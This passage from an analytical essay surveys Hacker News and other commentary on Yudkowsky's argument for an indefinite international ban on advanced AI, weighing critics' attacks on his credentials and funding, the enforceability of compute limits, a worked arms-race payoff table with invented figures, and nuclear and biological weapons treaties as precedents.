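Many critics discussed Yudkowsky rather than his argument. In the week of the article, Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) introduced him as "a self-taught researcher" and compared him to Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted that "the end" would come within fifteen years. The comparison is strange if the complaint is that Yudkowsky lacks credentials, because Ehrlich was a professor of biology at Stanford and was still wrong when he predicted mass famine from overpopulation, the prediction that made him famous.

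A New Statesman writer (2025) mocked Yudkowsky's literary output, which includes six volumes on rationality and a Harry Potter story of 661,619 words, and his belief that a digital copy of your brain would be you, so that you could live forever in the cloud. Readers who reject that belief could still accept his argument that AI would kill everyone, because the argument doesn't depend on it.

Others were suspicious of the money involved. PaulHoule, who had called the movement performative, compared it to Scientology in the same April 2026 thread. He argued that cults once lived off the labour and savings of many ordinary members, but that finding a few rich donors now pays better because wealth is so concentrated. In his account, Yudkowsky's ordinary followers are there to make the group look like a social movement. In the 2025 discussion of the TIME article on frontpage, constantcrying's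 joke that Yudkowsky was AI's best "hype man" implied instead that his warnings help sell AI.

In another Hacker News discussion from 2025, hollerith guessed that doomsaying had never brought in as much money as enthusiasm for AI. hollerith believed that Yudkowsky's institute was still funded by old donations from people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency and probably remembered him from his days as an optimist. hollerith thought Yudkowsky had changed his mind simply because he had learned more about AI. EA-3167 answered that he had listened to businessmen posing as experts and that "the quasi-religious subtext became text". When hollerith asked whether this meant Elon Musk and Sam Altman, EA-3167 said yes, and that both had every reason to hype AI, but neither commenter discussed whether AI would kill anyone.

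Most of this is irrelevant to the argument, but Yudkowsky asked readers to take some of his case on trust. He told them what "many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself" expected and gave few of the reasons, so readers who couldn't check the claim had to consider who was making it.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, treats this problem more carefully than any of the comments above. It grants that Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and that it is reasonable to defer to people who know a subject well. The accuracy of his earlier predictions about technology is then a better guide to how much to trust him than whether he went to university. A bad record would be a reason to trust him less, but it would not show that anybody knows how to make a superhuman AI care.

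### Whether the ban could work

Commenters in the small 2025 thread turned almost immediately to the ban. vouaobrasil quoted the article's opening line about a six-month pause and wanted to shut AI down "more than that, forever". Yudkowsky had also rejected the six months, but he wanted an indefinite ban because nobody could yet build the technology safely, whereas vouaobrasil thought the world was better off without it. sherdil2022 replied that the genie was out of the bottle, and az09mugen that Pandora's box was open.

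titanomachian, who wanted something more radical, also asked why people already living with nuclear weapons, neo-fascism and natural disasters should care about one more danger. In the 2026 thread tcoff91 gave a more specific version of this. To tcoff91 climate change was the biggest threat to the species, and robotics the only hope of acting against it on a large enough scale. For anyone who believes that, a ban on advanced AI has a cost in lives too.

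The genie and box metaphors fit ideas, which nobody can uninvent, better than they fit computer chips, which inspectors can count as long as a leading model needs thousands of them. In February 2026, goodmythical argued on Hacker News that this would not last, because closing datacenters would only put "massive pressure" on researchers to make models more efficient. The commenter added that the largest computing projects in history had been spread over far more than a handful of sites.

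Yudkowsky expected training to need less computing power over time, so he wanted the ceiling on it to fall. But a lower ceiling is harder to enforce. Suppose it starts at 10,000 chips and researchers halve the computation needed for training every year. After ten years the ceiling would have to be about ten chips, and inspectors would be looking for something that fits in a cupboard instead of a warehouse-sized building. A ban on publishing better training methods might slow this down, but the article doesn't propose one.

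vouaobrasil thought that anything short of a permanent ban would leave countries in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. hax0ron3 described the same trap in 2026: every important country knows that if it doesn't build the technology, others will outcompete it. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous each country thinks the technology is. Suppose a government values the present peace at 100, being the only one with superhuman AI at 125, racing neck and neck at 90, and being left behind at 50. Extinction is worth nothing, and its probability is the same whether one country builds the AI or both do. All these figures are invented.

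| What the two countries do | Value to you if the chance of extinction is 10% | Value to you if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 100 | 100 |
| Only you build | 112.5 | 62.5 |
| Only your rival builds | 45 | 25 |
| Both build | 81 | 45 |

At a 10% chance of extinction, you do better to build whether or not your rival does, and the same is true for your rival. You each end up with 81 instead of the 100 you would have had if neither had built, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, you still do better to build if your rival is building, since you may die either way and would rather not be left behind as well. But if your rival has stopped, you do better to stop too. Neither side then gains by cheating on a ban that the other is keeping, but it is hard for each to be sure that the other is keeping it. With these figures, the advantage of building when your rival has stopped disappears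 at a 20% chance of extinction.

The objection that rivals would build anyway is a strong one against a ban if governments don't believe the doom argument, and much weaker if they do. Yudkowsky seems to have understood this. He wanted China to see that the United States wasn't seeking an advantage, and he called anyone who talked of arms races "a fool". But people who talk of arms races are correct if governments don't believe the doom argument.

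### Nuclear and biological weapons

hax0ron3 could think of no case in history where the entire world had given up a technology because it looked too dangerous. squigz offered nuclear disarmament, biological weapons and perhaps anti-personnel mines. hax0ron3 answered that countries still develop all of these and would bring them out in any war for survival where they seemed useful. For biological weapons there is a notorious example. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against them in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme.

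dweinus thought that a ban doesn't have to be perfect. The weapons still exist, but fear and political pressure have slowed their development considerably and made the world safer. dpark replied that this missed the point. Nine countries have nuclear weapons despite every agreement, and if the goal is that nobody has the thing at all, "most countries" is not enough.

dpark is right if the doom argument is. A tenth nuclear power makes the world somewhat more dangerous, whereas one superhuman AI would be the end of it. But slowing things down is worth more than dpark allowed, because Yudkowsky wanted time for research. A leaky ban that delayed superhuman AI by thirty years might be enough for him. The weapons are also an imperfect precedent in a way that neither side mentioned. The great powers agreed to limit nuclear weapons after they had built large arsenals and knew what the bombs could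 do. Yudkowsky wants them to stop before anyone has the technology, on the strength of an argument.

dpark added in brackets that most countries may lack nuclear weapons only because the countries that have them would destroy anyone who tried to get them. If so, the treaties work because of a threat much like the airstrike that made Yudkowsky notorious.

A race to build superhuman AI could also lead to nuclear war. morningsam recalled an argument from around the time of GPT-4's release that if reaching superhuman AI first means total victory, a leader about to lose the race may decide there is nothing left to lose and launch a nuclear first strike. morningsam acknowledged that this might be irrational, since defeat could still be better than mutual genocide, but thought it worth keeping in mind. People who reject the ban because it risks nuclear war should probably consider this risk too.

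Other users doubted that any government would try. janalsncm thought that too many companies and states had invested in AI for Yudkowsky to stop it even if he became president of the United States. guelo gave up halfway through the long rebuttal Yudkowsky had published that day, but took him to be asking for treaties like those of the Cold War. guelo argued that such treaties were no longer available because the United States was wrecking the institutions of international law and AI investors now held power in its government. doctorpangloss called doomerism and its opposite "playful fantasies", arguing that a policy is worthless until somebody wins an election with it.
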